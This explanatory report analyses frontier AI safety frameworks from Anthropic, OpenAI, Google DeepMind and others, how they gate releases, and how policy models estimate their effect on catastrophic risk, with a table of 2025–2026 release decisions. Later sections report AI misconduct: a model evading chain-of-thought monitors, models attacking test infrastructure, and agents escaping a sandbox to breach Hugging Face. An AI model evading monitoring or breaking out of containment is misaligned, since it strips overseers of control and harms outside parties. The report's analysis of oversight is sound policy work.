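# Voluntary frontier AI safety frameworks as variables in policy models: how they gate releases and how their effect on catastrophic risk is estimated

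## What frontier safety frameworks are and what it means to model them

A frontier safety framework is a published policy that sets out how an AI company will keep its most advanced models from causing a catastrophe. The company lists the dangerous abilities it tests for, the level at which each ability calls for stronger protection (the capability threshold), the safeguards it will then add, and the circumstances in which it will hold a model back. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. No law required the first of these documents. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts of this kind remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into legal duties.

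To estimate how much frontier safety frameworks lower the chance of a catastrophe, analysts who model AI policy have to turn a written promise into a number or a rule of behavior. Much of the disagreement over what the frameworks achieve starts at that step.

### The conditional promise

The core of a framework is a promise that if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place before step Z. X is an ability, such as giving real help to a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. Y might be training the model to refuse such requests, monitoring for misuse, checking customers, or protecting the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who holds them run it. Z is a step the company wants to take, such as training the model further, using it in-house, or selling access to it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) summarized this promise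 as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels.

The promise is conditional because developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. In 2023 Anthropic compared this to a car industry in which any new car model might spontaneously acquire a rocket boost. Since a company in that position can't base its safety rules on known features, it can instead commit to checking often for new capabilities and to a set response when it finds one.

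A company may still release a model with a dangerous ability if safeguards reduce the risk enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company scored each model's risk before and after safeguards. After safeguards, a model had to score "medium" or below to be deployed and "high" or below to be developed further. The risk that remains after safeguards is called residual risk, and the release gate is the point at which the company weighs it and decides whether to release the model, release it with limits, delay it or withhold it. A company can have more than one gate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review between research and use by employees, and another before outside customers get access.

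### Where the frameworks came from

The idea came from ARC Evals (now METR), a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. On September 19, 2023, Anthropic (2023) adopted the first such policy, with a series of "AI Safety Levels" loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic promised to pause scaling its models, or delay deploying them, whenever its ability to build them got ahead of its ability to meet the next level's safety requirements. OpenAI's beta framework followed on December 18. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented Google DeepMind's version on May 17, 2024. It described "Critical Capability Levels" and early-warning tests meant to alert the company before a model reached one.

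Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the same basic scheme. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company committed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and would go ahead with a model only if it judged that residual risk would stay below them. In the extreme, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies set their own thresholds and make their own assessments, and the text contains no penalty for failing to follow through. It also allows a company to change its approach if it publicly explains why.

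Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The number was still twelve in September 2026, when Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) collected every public version of the documents. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different kind.

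Not all twelve companies make the full conditional promise. In METR's comparison, nine set capability thresholds and nine state conditions for halting a deployment, but only eight do both. The documents therefore do not support modeling the industry as bound by one rule.

### What counts as a catastrophe, and why release matters

Anthropic's first policy defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The definition excludes slower social harms to which AI contributes indirectly. Four kinds of danger recur across the frameworks, and a release decision affects each differently.

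For biological and chemical weapons, the danger from a model depends mostly on who can use it. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen does little harm while only vetted staff have access, but public release puts it within reach of the few people who would try. The release condition, or the form of access the company grants, therefore matters as much as whether the company releases the model at all. A company that runs the model on its own servers can refuse requests and ban users, but it loses that control if it publishes the weights for download.

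Similar reasoning applies to large cyberattacks, but defenders want the same ability so they can find and fix flaws first. Withholding a model therefore gives up some safety as well as revenue, and a modeler cannot assume that less access always means less harm.

Loss of control means that a model acts against its developers' intentions and people cannot stop it. Anthropic's 2023 policy placed this danger under "containment risks", which arise from merely possessing a powerful model, through theft or through the model's escape during internal use. A gate that applies only at public sale comes too late to prevent these harms. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports one such case from the summer of 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

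Automated AI research is the least intuitive of the four, since research is not itself harmful. Dragan and colleagues worry that a model able to do machine-learning research could spread other dangerous abilities or set off a rapid escalation that nobody can manage. The company that built the model can use it to speed up research without selling it to anyone, so public release matters mainly because it gives everyone else the same speedup.

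Companies' frameworks differ in which risks they address. According to METR's table, Meta's addresses only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a catastrophic risk in 2023 but later moved it out of its framework, as *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. In models, a framework's coverage is the share of total risk that comes from the kinds of harm it addresses. Coverage limits how much a framework could reduce total risk, even if the company followed it perfectly.

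### What a policy model does

A policy model has four parts: inputs, a mechanism, an outcome, and a comparison. The inputs are quantities such as how often companies finish new models, how likely their tests are to catch a dangerous one, and how much harm the safeguards prevent. The mechanism, usually a set of equations, turns these into an outcome, such as the probability of a catastrophe within ten years or the expected number of deaths. For the comparison, the analyst calculates the outcome with and without the policy, and the difference is the policy's estimated effect. The policy variable is the quantity that represents the policy and that the analyst changes between the two runs.

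The comparison is easy to get wrong because the frameworks contain a different baseline of their own. Anthropic's 2023 policy measured an AI model's added danger against a world with search engines and textbooks. It expressly excluded other companies' language models from that baseline, to avoid a "race to the bottom" in which each company excuses itself by pointing to the others. That rule is sensible for a company deciding whether its own product is dangerous. But a policy model has to estimate what happens if the company withholds the product, which depends heavily on the rivals that Anthropic's baseline excludes. Withholding an AI model that adds a great deal of risk compared with a textbook can change little if a competitor already sells an equally capable one.

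Papers that build such models are recent. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a 2026 preprint, cites work on idealized races between developers, ceilings for risk, and dangers that all developers share, and several of the papers it cites are also from 2026. The numbers in these papers mostly describe scenarios chosen to show how a mechanism behaves.

### Hazard and cumulative probability

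Many of these models express danger as a hazard: the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. Take a hazard of 1 percent a month, purely for illustration. Over a year the monthly rates add up to a cumulative hazard, written H, of 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The probability of a catastrophe within the year is then

1 − e^(−H) = 1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.113,

or about 11 percent. It comes out a little below 12 because the later months' hazard counts only if the earlier months passed safely. The gap widens with time. Ten years at the same rate give a cumulative hazard of 1.2, which cannot be a probability at all, and the formula turns it into about 70 percent.

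Hazards are convenient because the contributions of different dangers add. Suppose that weapons and cyberattacks addressed by a framework account for 0.6 percentage points of the 1 percent monthly hazard, and that the safeguards remove half of that. The monthly hazard falls to 0.7 percent, H for the year to 0.084, and the probability to about 8 percent. In this invented case, the framework lowers the probability by a little over three percentage points.

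By contrast, a delay lowers risk permanently only if someone uses the time to make the model safer or the world better protected against it. If the whole hazard comes from one model and the company holds that model back for two months, H for the year drops to 0.10 and the probability to about 9.5 percent. But if the company then releases the same model with the same safeguards, the hazard returns to its old rate, and the delay has only postponed the risk by two months.

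### Fixed and chosen variables

These calculations take the policy as given. Economists call a quantity exogenous when the analyst fixes it from outside the model, and endogenous when the actors inside the model choose it in response to their circumstances. An analyst who treats a framework as exogenous can estimate how much risk would fall if companies did what they wrote. If the framework is endogenous, the analyst also has to explain why a company would keep its promise when a rival is about to release a competing product. This approach is harder and needs assumptions about profits and beliefs that nobody can observe directly.

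Companies keep revising their frameworks, which makes it difficult to treat the text as fixed. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and version 3.4. Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions from several companies and found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. That figure should be treated with some caution because a language model did the first round of coding and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. It also doesn't show why the companies made the changes. Dragan and colleagues said at the outset that they expected Google DeepMind's framework to evolve with the science, and a company that drops a useless test weakens its text without raising risk.

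A company can also toughen its safeguards when it revises its framework. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and announced tougher safeguards, as its forthcoming model Astra appeared to have reached a critical threshold for cyber abilities. Whether the new text is stricter or looser, OpenAI was redrafting its rule just as the rule began to constrain it.

Vague wording gives companies discretion even when a framework's text doesn't change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed all twelve frameworks and concluded that loose commitments make it hard to predict what a company will decide, or to tell afterward whether it kept its word. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found fuller documents at five leading companies but judged that they still had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds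 or truly independent audits. A modeler who sets the policy variable to "the company follows its framework" therefore has to decide first what following it would involve.

Analysts represent these promises in four ways. The first treats a framework as a limit that companies obey, so that dangerous models are not released until safeguards have reduced the hazard found in testing. The second treats it as a choice that depends on competition, because a company that holds back alone loses customers and time to rivals and eventually loosens its own rule. The third treats it as a public signal that lets rivals hold back together, as in the "race to the top" that Anthropic (2023) hoped for when it announced its policy. The fourth treats it as a draft of law that can work only once a government makes it binding on every developer. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, was already describing the Seoul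 promises in those terms in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), as a foundation for "concrete domestic regulation".

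## What the frameworks require before a release

In December 2026, Anthropic's policy was at version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was the oldest of the three. Version 2 dates from April 15, 2025, and the rewrite OpenAI announced in August had apparently not appeared by December.

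### Anthropic

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was based on its AI Safety Levels, each with a fixed set of safeguards, and on the promise to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the rewritten policy lists, for each threshold, the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and a more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to alone.

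Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has four thresholds. A model crosses the one for known chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic then maintains its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers (separate models that screen for dangerous requests and answers), checks on users who want exemptions, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security controls.

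A model reaches the threshold for novel weapons if it could take the place of a world-leading specialist, one of a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic then applies protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses. It judges whether the team would need the specialist as if only the best AI models of 2023 were available, so the baseline doesn't change as newer models come out.

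A third threshold covers sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have broad access to sensitive assets. When a system crosses it, Anthropic mainly has to report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall risk.

The threshold for automated research is the most exact. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for an "effective scaleup" of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the speed means fitting two such years into one, which requires roughly a 9 × 9 = 81-fold scale-up. An 18-fold scale-up would equal only about 1.3 years of normal progress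 (ln 18 / ln 9 ≈ 1.3).

Anthropic can "observe or expect" this doubling, so the threshold can be met before the doubling occurs. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in a stock-market filing on November 10, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had judged, with stated uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Both judgments can be right because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. An analyst therefore can't code this threshold as a test that each new model passes or fails.

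Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work and have AI systems search the logs for problems, test its models' alignment systematically, and become better at finding flaws in its own safeguards than the outside participants in its bounty program. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached a version of the last goal, for its biological-weapons classifiers, on October 6. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets against which it will grade itself, and says explicitly that they are not hard commitments.

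Anthropic's testing schedule has become looser. Its first policy required tests every three months, and the company admitted to finishing one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, because rushed tests might not bring out a model's full abilities. In version 3.4, the company says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It now regularly publishes a Risk Report, a partly redacted assessment of the danger from all its models. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, puts the interval between reports at three to six months. He also lists who can veto a large advance in capabilities: the chief executive, the chief science officer, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects part of the board. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk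 Report, and it approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

Analysts will have some trouble deriving a hazard rate from these reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states its central claims about misaligned models as verbal likelihoods. For example, it describes hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely" and, if such misalignment did exist, catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

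### OpenAI

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and during development as well if the model is Critical.

OpenAI has acted before it was sure that a model had crossed a threshold. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after several days of tests and expert assessments it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI had taken the same approach to biology in 2025. The burden of proof matters in a policy model because poor tests make a company more cautious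 if it adds safeguards whenever it can't exclude danger, but let dangerous models through if it waits for a positive finding.

At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safety evidence and advises management, which makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. The company publishes its main findings in a system card, a report released with the model.

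Since August, OpenAI's practice has gone beyond its published text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that the company should have to document safety in a structured way before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. That would add a gate during training for every frontier model, whether or not it had reached Critical. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

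OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) presented it as an application of the Preparedness Framework, which "remains the foundation". However, the governance framework has a risk tier for harmful manipulation, whereas the Preparedness Framework no longer covers persuasion. OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because the topic did not fit its definition of severe harm, a reason Zvi quotes and disputes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

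### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. They also cover, in a more exploratory way, models that might undermine human control. Under version 3.0 of the framework, released in September 2025, the company follows its early-warning tests with a broader assessment, in which it decides explicitly whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). Before it launches a model that has reached a level, it reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk manageable. Models that reach a level for automated AI research also need this review before large-scale internal use.

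Version 3.1 made two main changes, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the critical ones and call for a proportionate response once a risk becomes significant. It also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

The table compares these rules. The entries for Meta and xAI describe their frameworks as of December 2025, when METR compared all twelve.

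| Company and version | Abilities tracked | Form of threshold | When it tests | What crossing requires | Who decides | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4, July 2026 | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | What a model could help people do, or do itself; for research, also the pace of progress | No fixed tests; Risk Reports every 3–6 months | Weapons: ASL-3 protections or stronger. Sabotage: reporting and monitoring. Research: security, logging, alignment tests, outside review | Chief executive, chief science officer, board, Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk Reports, roadmap, system cards |
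| OpenAI, 2, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry; cyber; AI self-improvement | What a model can do: High or Critical | Before a model moves to the next stage | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: also during development | Management, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; a board committee oversees | System cards |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1, April 2026 | Weapons; cyber; manipulation; AI research; loss of control | Mostly the severe harm a model would add | Early-warning tests as a model nears a level | Safety case; stronger security | Internal governance bodies | Model cards and safety reports |
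| Meta | Cyber; chemical and biological | Whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe | States a frequency | Has conditions for halting development | Has accountability measures | Framework |
| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control | Varies by risk | States no frequency | No condition for halting development | Has accountability measures | Framework |

### What the twelve policies have in common

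The clauses that all twelve companies' frameworks share are procedural. METR found that every framework includes accountability measures, such as internal oversight, and a policy for updating the document. Clauses that could delay a model are less common. METR counted nine frameworks with capability thresholds, nine with conditions for halting deployment, and eight with conditions for halting development. The last eight are from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Nvidia.

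Nine companies state how often they will test, but only seven address elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full capabilities. A company that skips elicitation may sincerely report that a model is below a threshold when a determined user could get it to perform above that threshold. Nvidia's framework sets a condition for halting development but doesn't state how often the company will test, so it doesn't determine when the company would find out that the condition applied.

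METR made its count before Anthropic rewrote its framework, so Anthropic is among the eight because of its earlier promise to pause, which version 3.0 dropped. An analyst who uses these counts as inputs for 2027 should at least recheck that entry.

### Ability and added harm

OpenAI's cyber thresholds concern what a model can do. In Help Net Security's paraphrase, a model is Critical if it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems on its own, or can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. OpenAI can, at least in principle, test for this in a laboratory without knowing who the attackers are or how quickly their victims patch software.

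Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on whether a model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". To apply that, the company also has to form a view of the world outside the laboratory. One way to write the calculation is

added harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × L,

where N is the number of groups that attempt a major attack in a year, p₀ and p₁ are each group's chances of success without and with the model, and L is the loss from a successful attack.

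A model that breaks into hardened test systems unaided counts as Critical for OpenAI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 groups try each year, a success costs $500 million, and severe harm begins at $1 billion. If the model raises each group's chance of success from 2 to 12 percent, the added harm is 200 × 0.10 × $500 million = $10 billion, and the model crosses the second kind of threshold too. If banks and power companies have already used similar models to find and fix most of their flaws, and the chance rises only to 2.5 percent, the added harm is $500 million. The model then stays below the second threshold, although its abilities are the same.

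A mediocre model might never find a new vulnerability but could still add harm by speeding up the routine parts of an attack. If 5,000 groups used it, each became one percentage point more likely to succeed, and each successful attack caused $50 million in damage, the expected added harm would be $2.5 billion.

A policy model can therefore treat OpenAI's threshold as a function of the AI model's ability alone. Google DeepMind's threshold also requires assumptions about attackers and defenders, and it can change while the AI model stays the same. If p₀ includes rivals' models that attackers can already use, each new model of similar strength adds little, and the industry as a whole could reach a dangerous level without any one company crossing its threshold.

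The frameworks set some thresholds relative to a baseline and others by a model's capabilities alone. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's threshold for fully automated research concerns what a model can do.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold of either type. Version 2 listed cyber operations as an ability under investigation, without deciding what level would call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic removed the category in version 3.0, and none of the four thresholds in version 3.4 replaces it. The company can still hold back a model because of its cyber abilities, and version 3.1 states explicitly that it may pause development whenever it sees fit. But an analyst who codes only what the policy requires would have to set the policy's direct coverage of cyberattacks by outside users to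 zero, even though Anthropic might well act.

### Which clauses an analyst can code

OpenAI's timing rule is the easiest to turn into code. Once the company has classed a model as High or Critical, the framework specifies whether safeguards are required before deployment or already during development. Anthropic's doubling rule could be written as an inequality if the analyst picks a measure of progress and a baseline, but the analyst would still have to determine whether automation caused the doubling.

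Perhaps the most exact rule at any of the three companies is outside its framework. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei, its chief executive, had recommended 60 to 90 days. He announced the wait in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he said he hoped to formalize such steps over time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company has set a date for a policy on the pace of development.

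Companies have to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that people won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and Google DeepMind has to find the remaining risk acceptable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about version 2, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't set a required level of assurance, and argues that this leaves "not much of a commitment". Zvi similarly reads version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework as a plan that rests on trust in the company.

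Anthropic reasonably replies that nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards future models will need, and its experience with the three-month interval suggests that an exact rule can make the work worse. Still, the vagueness affects a policy model's results. Suppose a quarter of the safeguard packages that reach a company's reviewers are inadequate, and the reviewers approve every adequate package. If they also approve 30 percent of the inadequate ones, about 9 percent of approved releases will have inadequate safeguards (0.075 / 0.825). If they approve 80 percent of them, the figure is 21 percent (0.20 / 0.95). Two companies with these different approval rates could both be complying fully with the same text, so the analyst needs a separate variable for how strict the reviewers are.

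## How release decisions were made in 2025 and 2026

Between May 2025 and December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta made at least eleven release decisions in which a dangerous ability or a safety problem visibly changed what the company did. This dataset is very small, and it is biased because it omits models that companies quietly dropped. It is still enough to show that coding each decision as "released" or "not released" works poorly, because nearly every model in it would be coded as "released".

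The companies released a model with added safeguards, released it only to selected users, delayed its release, or withheld it. Each decision changes a different part of a policy model. In the last section's formula for added harm, N × (p₁ − p₀) × L, added safeguards lower p₁, the chance that an attacker who has the model succeeds. Limiting release to selected users lowers N, the number of attackers who have the model. A delay by itself changes neither. Withholding a model removes the harm from that model, though not from a rival's.

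### Release with added safeguards

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, the first model to get them. Anthropic added the protections because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that Opus 4 crossed the threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Its tests hadn't shown that the model did, and it kept testing. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 the same day without the ASL-3 protections.

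OpenAI reasoned the same way two months later about ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates software for its user. The company rated it High in biology and chemistry while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, OpenAI also rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, High in cybersecurity as a precaution. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since then. OpenAI released all three systems with these precautionary ratings to the public.

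In June 2026 Anthropic released two models together, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. It judged in the system card that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups, but had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. An analyst who counts launches would record one decision although Anthropic made two, so it is probably better to count each combination of model, safeguards and permitted users.

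In October, OpenAI rated GPT-6.1 Terra Critical and still released it to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and to developers, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI had paused work on another model, GPT-6 Astra, because it might receive that rating. Terra kept the protections built for Astra, so the slow work of building them was already done. A policy model that assumes the same delay for every threshold crossing would therefore overstate how much the rule delays releases after the first one.

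Terra is also cheap, at $1 per million input tokens (the chunks of text a model reads), and OpenAI recommends it for high-volume work such as reading invoices. OpenAI reports that it matches Astra on one benchmark of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token. The lower price presumably gives many more people access to a Critical model, so safeguards that stop a fixed share of misuse attempts would let more of them through.

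### Release to selected users

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's policy no longer had a cyber threshold by then, so the company restricted the release at its own discretion.

OpenAI did something similar in November with GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for finding and exploiting security flaws. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that it went first to a few vetted customers of Daybreak Red. This is OpenAI's access tier for authorized work such as penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that the browser's developer, Mozilla, classed as high severity. The model had also helped develop working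 exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

These numbers show why OpenAI wanted to limit access to the model but didn't withhold it. Mozilla has begun to release fixes, and OpenAI sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. Restricting such a model also hinders defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its limits on Astra would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix vulnerabilities in their systems.

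Such restrictions may not last long. OpenAI planned to offer GPT-6 Cyber to all approved Daybreak Red customers within weeks, and on launch day it gave them all access to the previous version, GPT-5.6 Cyber. A modeler should therefore let the number of users grow over time.

### GPT-6 Astra

Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, fits three of the four outcomes. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber abilities, and it paused all internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

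The evidence grew stronger over the next three and a half weeks. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that developers had disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it escaped a hardened browser's sandbox, the sealed area meant to contain untrusted code, and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1.

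In the same announcement, OpenAI made its case for releasing the model. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving cyber help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps to test whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI concluded from these results that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is the standard in its framework.

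OpenAI released Astra despite some evidence that it is harder to monitor than Sol. The company monitors Astra partly by having other models read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, OpenAI reported that Astra controls this text better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI reasoned that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

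OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in stages on September 3. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organizations in OpenAI's Daybreak program got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to get it within days. Only a small group of testers could use its advanced cyber abilities, which OpenAI planned to extend to more defenders later.

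The length of the delay is hard to determine. OpenAI says it delayed "parts of Astra's development and release" over several weeks. The release came 27 days after the August 7 announcement, but the company would have spent some of that time on testing and preparation anyway.

### Delay and withholding

In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also postponed the company's open-weight model indefinitely for more safety work. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Aidan Clark, who led the project, as saying that OpenAI's bar for an open model was high. The company cannot recall published weights, so the release decision is its last chance to act. OpenAI published the weights on August 5, less than a month later.

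Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2026 that the company had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. Meta had disclosed in August that a Muse model hacked another company during a security test, but it isn't clear whether that incident caused the delay.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the only clear case of a model being withheld. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding the model back after its own researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior. Because Jain described a problem with Astra's tendencies rather than a new level of ability, a policy model in which only capability scores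 can stop a release would have predicted that Astra would be released.

An analyst can't distinguish withholding from delay until the company releases the model or abandons it. On November 18 OpenAI still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time. Statisticians call such a case censored, because the analyst knows that the wait had lasted at least 51 days since the announcement but doesn't know its final length. Coding it as a permanent ban would exaggerate the gate's effect, and dropping it would remove the strictest decision in the data.

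| Outcome | Model and date | Trigger | Limit or delay | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release with added safeguards | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out help with weapons | ASL-3 protections from launch | Anthropic still maintains these protections |
| | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Precautionary High rating, biology and chemistry | Safeguards for High from launch | OpenAI took the same precaution in cyber in 2026 |
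| | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Precautionary High rating, cyber | Safeguards for High from launch | Stronger safeguards at each later launch |
| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Abilities of Mythos 5 without safeguards | Different safeguards for each model | Anthropic updated both models |
| | GPT-6.1 Terra, October 2026 | Critical rating, cyber | Astra's protections | Paying users and developers got access at launch |
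| Release to selected users | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Skill at finding and exploiting flaws | Selected organizations only | Mythos 5 followed in June |
| | GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026 | Critical rating, cyber | A few vetted customers | OpenAI planned wider access within weeks |
| Delay | OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Need for more safety work | Indefinite when announced | OpenAI released it in under a month |
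| | GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Possible, then confirmed, Critical rating | Several weeks, then staged access | Advanced cyber abilities still restricted at launch |
| | A Meta Muse model, 2026 | Safety and security concerns | Length unclear | Unclear |
| Withholding | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unauthorized behavior | No release date given | Still held back on November 18 |

### Harm before release

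A release gate does not restrict what a model does inside the company. In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model were taking a hacking test when they escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced, on July 21, that its AI was responsible.

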